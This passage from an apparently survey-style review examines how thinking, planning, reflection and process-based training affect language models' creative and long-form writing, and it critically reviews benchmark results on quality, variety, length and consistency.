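Qwen3-8B gives the cleanest comparison because the same model was tested with thinking turned on or off through the system prompt. The other two columns compare models with different training, so those models may differ in more than thinking. In all three columns, the math scores changed greatly with thinking, while the writing scores hardly changed.

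Liu and colleagues express the changes as relative gains. These are 0.3 to 1.2 percent on the writing tests, 7 to 11 percent on MATH-500, and roughly 100 to 220 percent on AIME. Percentages like these depend heavily on the starting score. A model that starts at 20.9 can more than triple its score, but one that starts at 71.2 can't improve by more than about 40 percent even if it reaches 100. Here are three ways to describe what thinking did for Qwen3-8B:

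| Test | Points gained | Relative gain | Share of the missing points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 0.6 | 0.8% | 2% |
| HelloBench | 0.3 | 0.4% | 1% |
| MATH-500 | 9.6 | 11% | 73% |
| AIME 2025 | 46.4 | 222% | 59% |

Thinking helped twenty times as much on AIME as on MATH-500 when measured by relative gain, but it helped more on MATH-500 when measured by the share of missing points it recovered. The gains in writing are tiny on either measure, though the share of missing points means little for writing. A score of 100 on a math test means that every answer is right, but WritingBench is scored by a model trained as a critic, which may never give any text 100. A point at the bottom of its scale may also represent a bigger or smaller improvement than a point at the top.

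Comparing scores from the same judge is safer. Elsewhere in the study, Qwen3 scored 67.4 on WritingBench with 4 billion parameters and 71.8 with 8 billion, while GPT-5 scored 85.9. Thinking added 0.6 points, less than a seventh of the difference between the two Qwen3 models. The effect is therefore small even by the standards of this test, and some of the gains may be noise because the comparison has no margins of error.

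Thinking may still have improved the texts in ways the judges missed. Liu and colleagues checked some model judges, though not the ones behind these scores. They showed three experts each judge's scores and reasons for 100 texts, and the experts agreed with them in about 90 percent of cases. That is a much easier test than LitBench, because people may accept a score they would not have given themselves after reading a plausible argument for it.

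These averages also cover much more than stories. WritingBench has over 1,200 tasks, including legal and business writing, and HelloBench includes summaries and answers to questions. The averages don't show whether thinking helps more or less with fiction than with a contract. They are consistent with Sprague and colleagues' finding that planning a free-form answer first barely raised its score.

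To find out why thinking did so little, Liu and colleagues looked at what the models wrote while thinking. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 pick out five kinds of reasoning:

| Kind of reasoning | What it might look like in writing a story |
|---|---|
| Setting subgoals | First choose a setting, then outline the scenes. |
| Checking | Is it in the first person and under 500 words? |
| Backtracking | The ending ignores half of the request, so rewrite it. |
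| Working backward | Start from the solution and decide which clues it needs. |
| Summing up | The outline is done, and the dialogue comes next. |

On MATH-500, checking and backtracking contributed much to reaching the right answer. On WritingBench, the models rarely did either, and mostly set subgoals and carried them out. This fits the results from *Tree of Thoughts*, where revision improved the unplanned passages more than a plan did.

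The count doesn't prove that more checking would improve the writing. A story may have less to check than an equation. Liu and colleagues separate matters of taste from faults a judge can identify, such as repetition, factual errors and ignoring part of the request. They assume a model can find and fix such faults by rereading, and they later trained models to do so. Rewards for right answers may also have taught these models to check their math, as they did with R1-Zero, but few of the models were given a comparable incentive to reread a story.

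### Whether the drafts differ

A judge that reads one story at a time can't tell whether the model has written the same story fifty times. For someone who wants ideas to choose from, variety matters as much as the quality of each idea.

In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) compared Harry Potter fan fiction by people and models, and their results suggest that people vary much more. They collected passages of 200 to 250 words from a fan fiction site and measured how many had a close match in other samples. A second sample of human passages contained a match for 88.5 percent of them, while equally large samples from five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters matched only 46.7 percent on average. The models tended to miss unusual passages, such as those with characters from outside the series or with fragmentary sentences. The comparison is a little unfair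 to the models, which had only a one-line request for a story, while the fans were writing for a community with its own interests. It also doesn't measure the effect of prompts that ask for steps.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, did test the effect of planning on variety. They used the Vendi score, which estimates how many really different texts a collection contains. The calculation starts with a table of how similar each text is to every other, from 0 to 1. If $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ are the eigenvalues of that table (numbers that summarize its overall pattern) after division by the number of texts, then

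$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Bigr)$$

Two identical stories score 1 and two completely unrelated ones score 2. If two stories have a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the score is about 1.38. Geng and colleagues scored eight features separately, including the setting, the main character and the ending, and averaged the results.

A model could score high on variety by writing nonsense, so a story counted only if a judge model rated it at least 95 percent as highly as the average story the model being tested wrote directly for that prompt. The table shows the variety of the stories that passed. The first two models wrote 512 stories per prompt and the other two wrote 256, so the numbers are best compared within a column.

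| Method | GPT-OSS 120B | Inkling | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story only | 6.26 | 6.39 | 5.53 | 5.27 |
| Plan, then story | 5.94 | 6.00 | not tested | not tested |
| Verbalized sampling | 6.43 | 6.71 | 6.91 | 8.18 |
| Plan with random choices | 12.84 | 12.12 | 11.84 | 11.10 |

Asking for a plan first made the stories slightly less varied by this measure. For Inkling, an open model, this was because only 40 percent of its planned stories passed the quality filter, compared with 89 percent of the stories it wrote directly. Before the filter, its planned stories were a little more varied. The plans may have been worse than usual because the researchers generated them at a higher temperature. In ordinary chat, planning made responses more varied, raising GPT-OSS's score from 2.62 to 3.42 and Inkling's from 2.75 to 3.60.

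All the models had thinking turned on, so even the stories in the first row came after a chain of thought. The experiment therefore shows what a separate plan adds to a model that is already reasoning, but not whether the reasoning itself makes stories more alike. Althoubi's results in mathematics, where wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on, make that effect plausible, but they may not apply to plots.

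Verbalized sampling, which Jiayi Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, prompts a model for several responses at once, each with an estimate of its probability. The model writes each response with the earlier ones in its context, which makes repetition easier to avoid. The method increased variety for all four models, most clearly for GPT-5.5. But fewer than half of the stories Opus 4.8 wrote this way passed the quality filter, compared with about 80 percent of those it wrote one at a time.

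The last row shows Geng and colleagues' own method, which also has the model plan the story but makes the choices at random. The model first names four decisions that will shape the story, such as where it takes place. It lists at least 32 options for the first decision, and a random number generator picks one. The model then lists options that fit this choice for the next decision. If the story is set in ancient Rome, the options might include gladiators or a conspiracy in the senate. Four decisions with 32 options each allow about a million combinations. At the end, the model proposes several complete plans, the software picks one at random, and the model writes the story.

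This roughly doubled the variety. It also raised the judge's average quality scores for three of the four models. Opus rose from 15.2 to 17.3 out of 20, while Inkling fell from 17.0 to 16.0. The researchers measured variety in the same features they had told the models to vary, but they also listed those features in the prompts for the other methods.

Most of the benefit disappears if the model makes the choices itself. With 128 stories per prompt, Opus scored 10.08 when the random number generator made the choices. When Opus had to choose at random from its own lists, it scored 6.75, because it kept choosing options from the middle. When it made the four decisions one after another without listing any options, it scored 7.50. This was still higher than its score with twice as many directly written stories, so making several decisions in words seems to add some variety. Writing a single overall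 plan didn't add variety, at least for the two models tested.

One prompt asked for a short horror story about an apartment house in Singapore. Each method produced 256 stories, and only the method with random choices produced any in the second person. In the paper's example from that method, "you" move into a nearly empty block. The directly written example follows a woman called Mei, and the verbalized sampling example follows a man called Ravi. But all three begin with someone moving into a flat that is suspiciously cheap or cheap for a bad reason. The random choices changed the narrator but kept the most obvious premise, and a score averaged over eight features can easily hide that.

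*Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) added a different kind of step, a short piece of advice called a primer. One model reads the request and writes the primer, and a second model reads both and responds. When asked to describe the first thing a time traveler notices, the second model wrote about a shimmering sky and floating platforms without a primer. Given the advice to choose one object that shouldn't exist in that era, it wrote about an obsidian tablet with strands of glowing metal inside.

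They tested this on 100 open-ended requests, with 64 responses to each. At first both models were Qwen3-8B, without any special training. With primers, the average distance between responses rose from 12.3 to 20.6 out of a maximum of 100. Quality was about the same, at 90.5 without primers and 91.7 with them. But the responses didn't contain many more distinct ideas. When the researchers grouped responses that were essentially equivalent, the number of groups only rose from 18.1 to 20.0, within the margin of error.

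Training the model that writes the primers made a much bigger difference. Qwen3-8B's responses then formed 45.3 groups, although their quality fell to 85.7. The same primers also worked on models that weren't involved in the training. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 64 responses included an average of only 2.8 different ones without primers and 28.5 with them, and its quality score rose from 90.2 to 94.3. Many of the requests were for very short pieces, like a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog or a four-character password, so it isn't clear that a primer would do as much for the plot of a novel.

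A primer is a written step that comes before the answer, and a model could presumably write one in its own chain of thought. Albalak and colleagues doubt that this would work as well as a primer from outside. They argue that models learn to aim for the best response, which makes it hard for the same model to also explore less likely ones, and that an outside primer pushes the model toward responses it wouldn't otherwise have produced. They didn't compare the two.

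## Planning before writing and planning while writing

A text of a few paragraphs is too short for its plan to go out of date. In a text of thousands of words, the writer has to decide whether to fix the plan at the start or keep revising it while writing. Researchers were comparing these two approaches before chain-of-thought prompting existed.

### A plan of five words

In *Plan-and-Write*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2019) trained small neural networks on about 98,000 five-sentence stories to write a story from a title. The plan, which they call a storyline, has one word for each sentence. To get example storylines, they used a program to pick the most important word from each sentence of a story written by a person. For "The Bike Accident", the words are Carrie, bike, sneak, nervous and leg. In the story, Carrie sneaks rides on her sister's bike, gets nervous on a hill, crashes and cuts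 her leg.

One version of the system uses the title to choose all five words of the storyline, then writes the story. The other chooses a word, writes a sentence, and chooses the next word based on what it has written so far. Neither version checks the finished story, although the software prevents words from repeating in a storyline.

Readers compared stories for 300 titles and preferred those written with the fixed plan to those written with the alternating one by 50 percent to 30 percent. They also preferred both kinds to stories from similar systems that had no plan, by 41 to 34 percent for the fixed plan and 43 to 27 percent for the alternating one.

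Two stories titled "The Virus" show what a fixed plan adds. In the alternating version, someone is working on a computer, then can't find it and looks all over the house, and no virus appears. In the fixed-plan version, the narrator's computer has a virus, the narrator fails to fix it, and a repair company finds the problem. But a fixed plan didn't prevent contradictions. In another fixed-plan story, Joe has no money for glasses and buys a pair anyway.

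A year later, *MEGATRON-CNTRL* (2020) reported the opposite result with a newer kind of model. Planning sentence by sentence lowered its repetition score to 20.0 percent, compared with 23.9 percent for a fixed plan. But that system also looked up relevant facts before each sentence. Without the facts, the two kinds of planning scored almost the same, 23.6 and 24.0 percent, so the facts probably mattered more than when the planning happened.

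### Putting the plan back in front of the model

Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Re3*, had GPT-3 write stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words from a short premise. The model could see only 1,024 tokens at a time in these experiments, so most of the story was out of view by the end. Their system chooses what the model sees before each passage. It has four stages:

1. **Plan.** GPT-3 expands the premise into a one-sentence setting, up to three characters and a three-point outline.
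2. **Draft.** It writes four passages for each outline point. Each time, the software builds a new prompt from relevant notes, the earlier outline points, a summary of recent passages, the current outline point and the last passage word for word.
3. **Rewrite.** GPT-3 produces alternative versions of the passage. Two smaller models score them for coherence with the story so far and relevance to the outline, and the software keeps the best.
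4. **Edit.** The system keeps a list of facts about each character, such as age and occupation, and tries to correct any passage that contradicts it.

Yang and colleagues describe the drafting stage as a generalization of chain-of-thought prompting. The model plans once, and a reminder of the fixed outline precedes every passage.

Readers judged 60.0 percent of these stories to have a coherent plot, compared with 45.7 percent when GPT-3 saw only the premise and the most recent text. In further comparisons, removing the plan lowered the figure from 63.3 to 46.7 percent, and removing the rewriting stage lowered it from 56.0 to 42.3 percent. The *Tree of Thoughts* experiment couldn't separate the effect of planning from that of choosing among drafts, but here both helped by similar amounts. The editing stage made no significant difference.

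One of the stories shows how the reminders work. In the outline, Shannon travels to the 19th century and falls in love with a man called Jaxon. The draft begins with Shannon on her way to see her friend Hannah, and soon Jaxon proposes to Hannah. But the later outline points pair him with Shannon, and the story returns to the outlined plot.

Jaxon still had two contradictory roles. The editing stage was meant to catch such mistakes, but in a separate test its detector scored only 0.684, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The detector also checks only facts about characters, so it would miss a change in the position of the light switch in Vera's cellar.

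DOC, a 2023 successor by the same research group, makes the outline more detailed before drafting begins. A controller then steers word choice toward the current outline point. AgentWrite, from the LongWriter project, is designed to produce long texts. A model divides the requested text into sections, gives each one a word budget, and writes them in order. LongWriter used the resulting texts to train models to produce long outputs in one go.

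| Method | What goes in | What the model can see as it writes | What the system checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-Write | a title | the storyline and earlier sentences | repeated words in the storyline |
| Re3 | a premise | the outline, notes, a summary and the last passage | coherence, relevance and facts about characters |
| DOC | a premise | a more detailed outline and recent text | fit with the current outline point |
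| AgentWrite | a request with a target length | the outline with its word budgets and the text so far | nothing once a section is written |

All of these methods except the alternating version of Plan-and-Write finish the outline before writing the first sentence. If the draft improves on the outline in chapter 3, the outline for chapter 4 stays the same.

### A collapse in length

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *IS-CoT*, argue that a plan made once loses its influence as the text gets longer. They began by asking four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) for texts of 500 to 32,000 words, using 30 prompts in English and Chinese. GPT-4o mini scored the quality of each text from 0 to 100. A second score measured how close the text came to the requested length. If $l$ is the requested length and $l'$ the actual one, that score is

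$$S_l=\begin{cases}100\cdot\max\left(0,\;1-\dfrac{l'/l-1}{3}\right) & \text{if } l'>l\\[2ex]100\cdot\max\left(0,\;1-\dfrac{l/l'-1}{2}\right) & \text{if } l'\le l\end{cases}$$

A text of half the requested length gets 50, and one of a third or less gets 0.

Quality fell by an average of 5.8 points between the shortest and longest requests. The length score fell much further, to about 15 for requests of 8,000 words and below 10 for 16,000 and 32,000. A model asked for 8,000 words would score 15 if it wrote just under 3,000. A model that never wrote more than 5,000 words would score zero on the two longest requests.

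So the collapse is mainly in length. The models stopped early, but what they wrote was only somewhat worse. The quality scores are weak evidence of how good a 32,000-word text would be, because the judge mostly scored much shorter ones.

Sun and colleagues blame the fading influence of the initial plan, but this experiment doesn't test that explanation. Three of the four models don't have a separate thinking phase, so they may have had no explicit plan. DeepSeek-R1, the one reasoning model, did best on both scores.

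### Why thinking first seemed to help so much

The researchers then used the LongBench-Write writing tasks to compare three reasoning models with counterparts that write straight away. The reasoning model scored higher in every pair, by an average of 14.6 points for the two models based on Llama and 9.2 for the two GLM models. These are large gains, whereas in the *R²-Write* comparison thinking raised writing scores by only 0.3 to 1.2 percent.

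Part of the explanation is what the benchmarks measure. The overall score on LongBench-Write is the average of quality and length. Thinking raised both scores, but a model could gain 14.6 points overall by raising its length score alone by about 29. Length can easily dominate the total. GPT-4o scored 85.9 for quality and 57.3 for length, an average of 71.6. Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, scored lower for quality (83.8) but averaged 83.5 because it kept closer to the requested length.

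The reasoning model in the Llama pair also had extra training on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, which could have improved its writing even without a thinking phase. The fairest comparison in *R²-Write* turned thinking on and off in a single model, and the gain was tiny.

Thinking first helped, but it didn't prevent scores from falling as the requested texts got longer. The best of the three reasoning models, from the Qwen3 family, lost 10.9 points on quality and 13.5 on length.

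### Planning again after every section

IS-CoT (Interleaved Structural Chain-of-Thought) spreads the planning through the text. The model starts with a global plan that divides the work into sections, each with a word budget. For each section, it writes a local plan, then the section itself, and then a reflection in which it estimates the number of words so far, looks for problems and adjusts what comes next.

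In an example from Sun and colleagues, the request is for about 2,000 words on hiking. The local plan allots 150 words to the introduction, which is to open with a vivid image. After writing the introduction, the model estimates that it has used 180 of the planned 2,100 words, notes that this is slightly over the introduction's limit, and moves on to the first main section.

To teach a model this routine, the researchers had two larger models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, write thousands of texts in this format. If a model finished a reflection before reaching the target length, the software made it begin another local plan. The researchers kept 4,988 texts that scored above 90 for length and passed a quality check. Nearly half are artistic writing such as novels and scripts, and more than 60 percent are over 2,000 words long. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the complete texts,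 including the plans and reflections. They call this process supervision, but the term applies only in the wider sense of learning from examples.

The resulting model, IS-Writer-8B, averaged 88.3 on LongBench-Write and beat both of its much larger teacher models. The table breaks down its lead on the longest tasks, which ask for 4,000 to 20,000 words.

| Model | Length score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
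| IS-Writer-8B | 86.8 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.2 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.3 | 88.5 |

The teachers wrote better but stopped too soon. On the literature and art section of WritingBench, IS-Writer-8B scored 8.68 out of 10, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3.2's 8.73.

### What the interleaving added

Sun and colleagues trained two reduced versions of the model to see which parts of the routine mattered. One leaves out the reflections. The other also leaves out the local plans, so it makes a global plan and then writes the whole text. For tasks of 4,000 to 20,000 words, the results were:

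| Version | Length score | Quality score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 62.4 | 69.7 | 66.0 |
| Global plan, then text | 84.2 | 81.9 | 83.0 |
| Global and local plans, no reflection | 81.8 | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| Full routine | 86.8 | 84.2 | 85.5 |

The full routine improved the average by 19.4 points, but a single plan at the start was enough to gain 17 of them. Planning and reflecting during writing added only 2.4. This counts against the claim that a single plan is not enough, because a model with one plan did nearly as well as the full routine on texts where such plans are supposed to fail.

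The single plan may not account for all 17 points either. The version that used it was also trained on thousands of texts, most of them long and all close to their target length. The researchers didn't train a version on these texts without any plan, so the 17 points could come largely from practice at writing to length.

*IS-CoT* draws a different conclusion from its averages across all lengths. The full routine gained 4.7 points over the original model, while the version with only a global plan gained 0.6. The plan-only version gained less because it got worse at keeping to length on shorter tasks. For requests of 2,000 to 4,000 words, its length score was 80.5, compared with 90.0 for the original model and 87.7 for the full routine. Interleaving therefore helped, but mostly by preventing a loss on texts that the original model already handled well.

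Leaving out the reflections lowered the length score on the longest texts by five points but did not reduce quality. This suggests that the reflections were useful mainly for tracking word count. A novelist would hope to learn more than that from rereading a chapter, and a model trained on better reflections might also get more from them.

### Contradictions from 10,000 to 100,000 words

A story can reach its target length and still contradict itself on details such as where a light switch is. *IS-CoT* bases its quality scores on a judge's general impression, so they don't measure how often this happens.

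Li and colleagues also counted contradictions in the output of some systems built for long texts. LongWriter-Zero, a model trained to write at length, had 0.669 contradictions per 10,000 words, and SuperWriter, which works in several stages, had 0.674. DOME, which updates its outline as it writes and stores facts in a database, had 1.033. All three rates were several times that of GPT-5 without any such help. These comparisons are between whole systems built on different models, so they don't show what the planning contributed.

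Avoiding some mistakes requires remembering text from further back in the story. When a story contradicted itself about geography, the two passages were an average of 31 percent of the story's length apart, compared with 5 percent for slips in the narrator's point of view.

The true rates are probably higher, because Li and colleagues' checking model found only 55 percent of the 1,000 errors they planted in 200 stories. Two professional web novelists found an average of 14 or 17 percent (the paper gives both figures). Ordinary readers may well miss most contradictions too, at least the minor ones.

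All of those stories were meant to be 8,000 to 10,000 words long. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) generated stories of up to 100,000 words, the length of a full novel. Their system, NSTAgent, begins with a chapter outline and never changes it. After each chapter, the model updates a record with three parts: the current state of each character, past events that might matter later, and anything the story has set up but not yet resolved. After chapter 2 of the mystery about Vera, the model might record that she claims never to have visited the house, that she found the switch at once, and that the detective has yet to explain how. The model can also search or reread earlier chapters.

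A simpler comparison system uses the same outline but replaces the record with a summary, which the model rewrites after every chapter. Details that seem minor can drop out of a summary before they matter in a later chapter.

Contradictions are hard to count in stories this long. A judge model reading complete stories from an early version of the system reported an average of 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words and 9.3 at 100,000. That is only two and a half times as many in five times the length, probably because the judge couldn't list them all. Wan and Chen therefore had it count only the contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words, while checking those words against everything before them. The table gives the number per 10,000 words.

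| Model and memory | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, record | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

With a summary, the rate at 100,000 words was 29 percent higher than at 10,000 for DeepSeek and 41 percent higher for GPT-5.6 Luna. With the record, the increases were only 13 and 6 percent. Both systems kept the outline fixed for all 40 chapters, so a long story can remain fairly consistent without replanning, as long as the model keeps good notes. Wan and Chen didn't test a version that revised the outline, which might have done better.

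An outline alone reduced contradictions less. In 10,000-word stories, DeepSeek made about as many contradictions with an outline and a summary (9.2) as when it wrote the whole story in one go (9.3), though GPT-5.6 Luna's count fell from 8.0 to 6.7. DOME produced more contradictions than writing in one go with both models (16.8 with DeepSeek and 11.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna), despite making about 3,500 calls to DeepSeek for a single story.

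These rates are many times higher than those of Li and colleagues because the two judges count differently. In a test with planted contradictions, Wan and Chen's judge found essentially all of them, even when the two statements were 100,000 words apart, but it typically counted each one under about four types of error. It also wrongly flagged 79 percent of the harmless pairs planted as controls, mostly because the inserted text read like a change of style. The table is useful for comparing the two kinds of memory, but not for counting the mistakes in a novel.

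The record was much better at reducing contradictions about plain facts than at reducing abandoned plot lines, even though it lists every clue that still needs a payoff. DeepSeek's contradictions about names fell from 0.75 to 0.19, and those about appearance from 1.32 to 0.65. At 100,000 words, abandoned plot lines fell from 1.18 to 0.85 with DeepSeek but only from 1.94 to 1.90 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Yun and colleagues also found that a list of open clues did little for three of the four models they tested.

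Rereading and note-taking both helped reduce contradictions. DeepSeek's 20,000-word stories had 8.4 contradictions per 10,000 words with the full system, 9.4 without the record, and 9.8 with the record but no way to reread earlier chapters.

### Where book-length fiction stands

Models can now produce novel-length text cheaply. A 100,000-word story by DeepSeek-V4-Flash with NSTAgent took about 260 model calls and cost $1.32. Sun and colleagues found that models stop early, and newer models still do, though less. When asked for 10,000 words in one go, GPT-5.6 Luna came within 20 percent of the target on 74 percent of its first attempts, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on 21 percent.

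Researchers who need long stories still tend to build them in pieces. To compare fictional settings, *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) had models write one chapter at a time, each based on what came before. It dropped several open models that kept breaking off, repeating themselves or switching languages.

It is much less clear whether the resulting books are good. Wan and Chen's judge gave NSTAgent's stories about 9.2 out of 10 for writing at 100,000 words and 9.0 to 9.3 at 10,000 words. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to show a difference, and no human readers rated the stories. Neither of the two models is the strongest available in late 2026, so the best current models may write more consistent novels.

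*MultiGhostBench* (2026) is a collection of generated books for testing whether software can tell which model wrote a text. Two volunteers rated each book from five randomly chosen passages, and the researchers concluded that the quality was adequate. A reader who sees only five passages can judge the prose but is unlikely to notice if a clue from chapter 2 never comes up again.

*Narrative World Model* (2026) describes a more elaborate memory, with notes organized by concepts from the study of narrative. It tests the notes by asking questions about existing stories. Whether models write better with them is still untested, and the paper proposes testing this by having models continue stories for 10 to 15 chapters.

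Better notes may not improve a model's narrative voice. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) observes that long fiction by language models still tends to sound like an assistant, and attributes this to training that rewards being helpful and honest. Novels depend on liars, unreliable narrators and characters who do what the reader hopes they won't. An outline can include a character's lies, but the model still has to write them convincingly throughout the book. The paper proposes training models on novels written by people, using summaries of each book, from the whole plot down to single scenes, as the plan.

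## Training models on the process of writing

Training can give a model new habits, whereas a prompt can only draw on those it already has. Researchers have tried two ways of training models on the writing process. One is to show the model examples of a writer's decisions along with the finished text, as IS-CoT did with plans and reflections from larger models. The other is to let the model write and reward steps in its process, such as a useful plan or a well-judged correction.

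Examples of the writing process are hard to find because writers rarely record their decisions. A published story doesn't include the endings its author rejected, so researchers have to reconstruct the process from the text.

### Working backward from finished texts

In *COIG-Writer*, 100 university students did the reconstruction after eight hours of training. They worked from Chinese texts that had appeared online after October 2022. For each text, a student wrote a prompt that could have led to it, then an account of the decisions that could have led from the prompt to the text. Eight graduate-level experts in Chinese literature checked the results. They accepted about 70 percent at first and sent most of the rest back for revision. The finished dataset has 1,665 triples of prompt, reasoning and text, covering 51 genres from martial-arts fiction to advertising. On average, the reasoning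 is 1,089 characters long and the text 2,214.

The accounts are educated guesses, since the students hadn't written the texts. A student may give a neat reason for an ending that the author chose on instinct. Such errors matter less for training than they would for literary history, because the reasoning only has to lead to good writing.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the triples, mixed with different amounts of general data in Chinese and English. They trained a baseline model on 20,000 general examples alone. Four graduate-level evaluators then compared the models' responses to 204 Chinese and 353 English requests, without knowing which model wrote each one. The table shows how often the model trained on each mixture beat the baseline. Vocabulary variety is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words.

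| Creative examples | General examples | Wins in Chinese (%) | Wins in English (%) | Vocabulary variety in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,665 | 0 | 35.78 | 23.51 | 0.522 |
| 1,665 | 2,000 | 42.16 | 30.03 | 0.578 |
| 1,665 | 10,000 | 50.00 | 42.21 | 0.576 |
| 1,665 | 20,000 | 62.75 | 46.46 | 0.593 |
| 0 | 20,000 | (the rival) | (the rival) | 0.678 |

The best mixture won 128 of the 204 Chinese comparisons, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries. It and its rival had trained on the same 20,000 general examples, so the 1,665 triples must have made the difference. One request was for a critical reinterpretation of "Wu Song Fights the Tiger", a famous episode in Chinese fiction. The best mixture included the criticism, the model trained only on the triples retold the story, and the model trained only on the general examples wrote about loosely related things.

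### Five conclusions that go too far

*COIG-Writer* credits the gain to process supervision, but does not report results for a model trained on the same prompts and texts without the reasoning. Each triple contains a good human-written text as well as the reconstructed reasoning, so the model may have improved just by imitating better prose.

They also propose that the reasoning teaches "narrative logic" while the general data maintains "linguistic expression". When they read the outputs, they found that the model trained only on the triples wrote well-organized but stilted stories, while the rival model wrote fluent paragraphs with little connection between them. The theory fits those impressions, but the win rates can't be used to test it because they record only which response an evaluator preferred overall.

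Another conclusion is that a model needs at least twelve general examples for every creative one. However, the number of creative examples was fixed, so changing the ratio also changed the total amount of data. The weaker mixtures may have performed worse because they contained less data overall. The model trained only on the triples had 1,665 examples, while the model it was compared with had 20,000. The 1:12 mixture was also the largest in the experiment, so a higher share of general data might have worked even better. Separating the effect of the ratio from that of the amount of data would require varying the number of creative examples too, which the researchers recommend for future work.

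The researchers concluded from the English results that creative skills don't transfer between languages. The best mixture won 164 of 353 English comparisons. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. The data are compatible with a true win rate between about 41 and 52 percent, so they rule out a benefit as large as the one in Chinese but not a very small one. The paper's abstract puts the gap between the languages at 89.26 percentage points, but the difference between the win rates, 62.75 percent in Chinese and 46.46 percent in English, is 16.29 points. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the Chinese cultural framing of the data or a lack of English creative examples caused the English result.

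The claim about vocabulary is the weakest. The researchers conclude that variety goes with lower quality and may hide poor logic, because the rival had the most varied vocabulary and lost to the best mixture. But among the four models trained on the triples, quality roughly rose with variety, with the least varied model doing worst and the most varied doing best. The claim therefore depends entirely on the rival, which, unlike the others, had no creative training.

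None of this tests control over long texts, such as keeping track of a clue that goes unmentioned for 18 chapters. The best mixture's Chinese responses averaged only 1,120 characters.

### Searching for the plan behind a story

Having people reconstruct the reasoning is slow. Wang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, automated the work and produced 20,000 examples. They look for the plan that makes a known good text most predictable to a language model. Their measure is perplexity, which for a text $y$ of $N$ tokens, a request $x$ and a plan $z$ is

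$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x,z)=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(y_i\mid x,z,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\Bigr)$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among four. The method looks for the plan with the lowest value:

$$z^*=\arg\min_z \mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x,z)$$

Nobody could try every possible plan, so the search starts with one and improves it a piece at a time. A model reads the request and the finished text and writes out the thinking that might have led from one to the other. It then proposes several more detailed versions of one segment of that thinking. The software keeps whichever version gives the text the lowest perplexity, or the original segment if none is better, and moves on to another segment. The search ends after ten steps or when the score falls to 0.25. (Perplexity can't be lower than 1, so this threshold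 is presumably its logarithm.)

The weakness of this method is that the model is given the text it is supposed to plan. In the mystery about Vera, a plan stating that she finds the switch too quickly would make chapter 2 more predictable. A plan that quoted the chapter word for word would make it even more predictable but be useless as an example of planning. Wang and colleagues' instructions forbid copying, but plans still score higher when they give away more of the text.

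They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepWriter, on these examples and on reasoning about mathematics, programming and science. They also trained reduced versions. A language model scored the results on WritingBench, which has six areas, one of them literature and art.

| Training data | Average of six areas | Literature and art |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 71.7 | 70.6 |
| Plans before the search improved them | 68.0 | 65.6 |
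| Plans without phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait" | 69.2 | 62.0 |
| No literature or everyday-life examples | 70.8 | 69.8 |
| No writing examples at all | 62.6 | 57.7 |

The second row is the best evidence that the quality of the plan matters, because the finished texts were the same and only the plans differed. The last row can't show what the plans contributed, because removing the writing examples removed both the plans and the texts.

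Literature and everyday life make up more than half of the writing examples, yet removing them lowered scores by less than a point, even in literature. Removing the hesitations lowered the literature score by 8.6 points. Perhaps the model mostly learned a general habit of reconsidering its plans, which it could pick up from advertising copy as easily as from fiction.

### The same texts with and without the reasoning

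Two other teams compared training on the writing process with training on the finished texts alone, which neither *COIG-Writer* nor Wang and colleagues report doing. In *R²-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built their training examples with two models, a writer and a judge. The writer produces a draft, and the judge scores it and lists its faults. The writer then rewrites the judge's comments as first-person reflections ("Wait, I found that...") and revises the draft. This repeats for up to three rounds. In the resulting training example, the thinking consists of the early thoughts, the first draft and the reflections that led to a higher score, and the answer is the last revision.

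*DPWriter* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 43,000 writing examples, some of them from *COIG-Writer*. GPT-4.1 read each finished text and wrote a five-part plan for it, covering the audience, the information and point of view, the structure, the style, and the effect on the reader. Longer reasoning follows the plan.

Both teams also trained models on finished texts alone. The table gives the WritingBench scores, which Liu and colleagues report out of 100 and Cao and colleagues out of 10.

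| Model | Finished texts only | Texts with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (Liu and colleagues) | 76.70 | 80.71 |
| Qwen3-4B (Cao and colleagues) | 5.87 | 6.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Cao and colleagues) | 4.56 | 4.95 |

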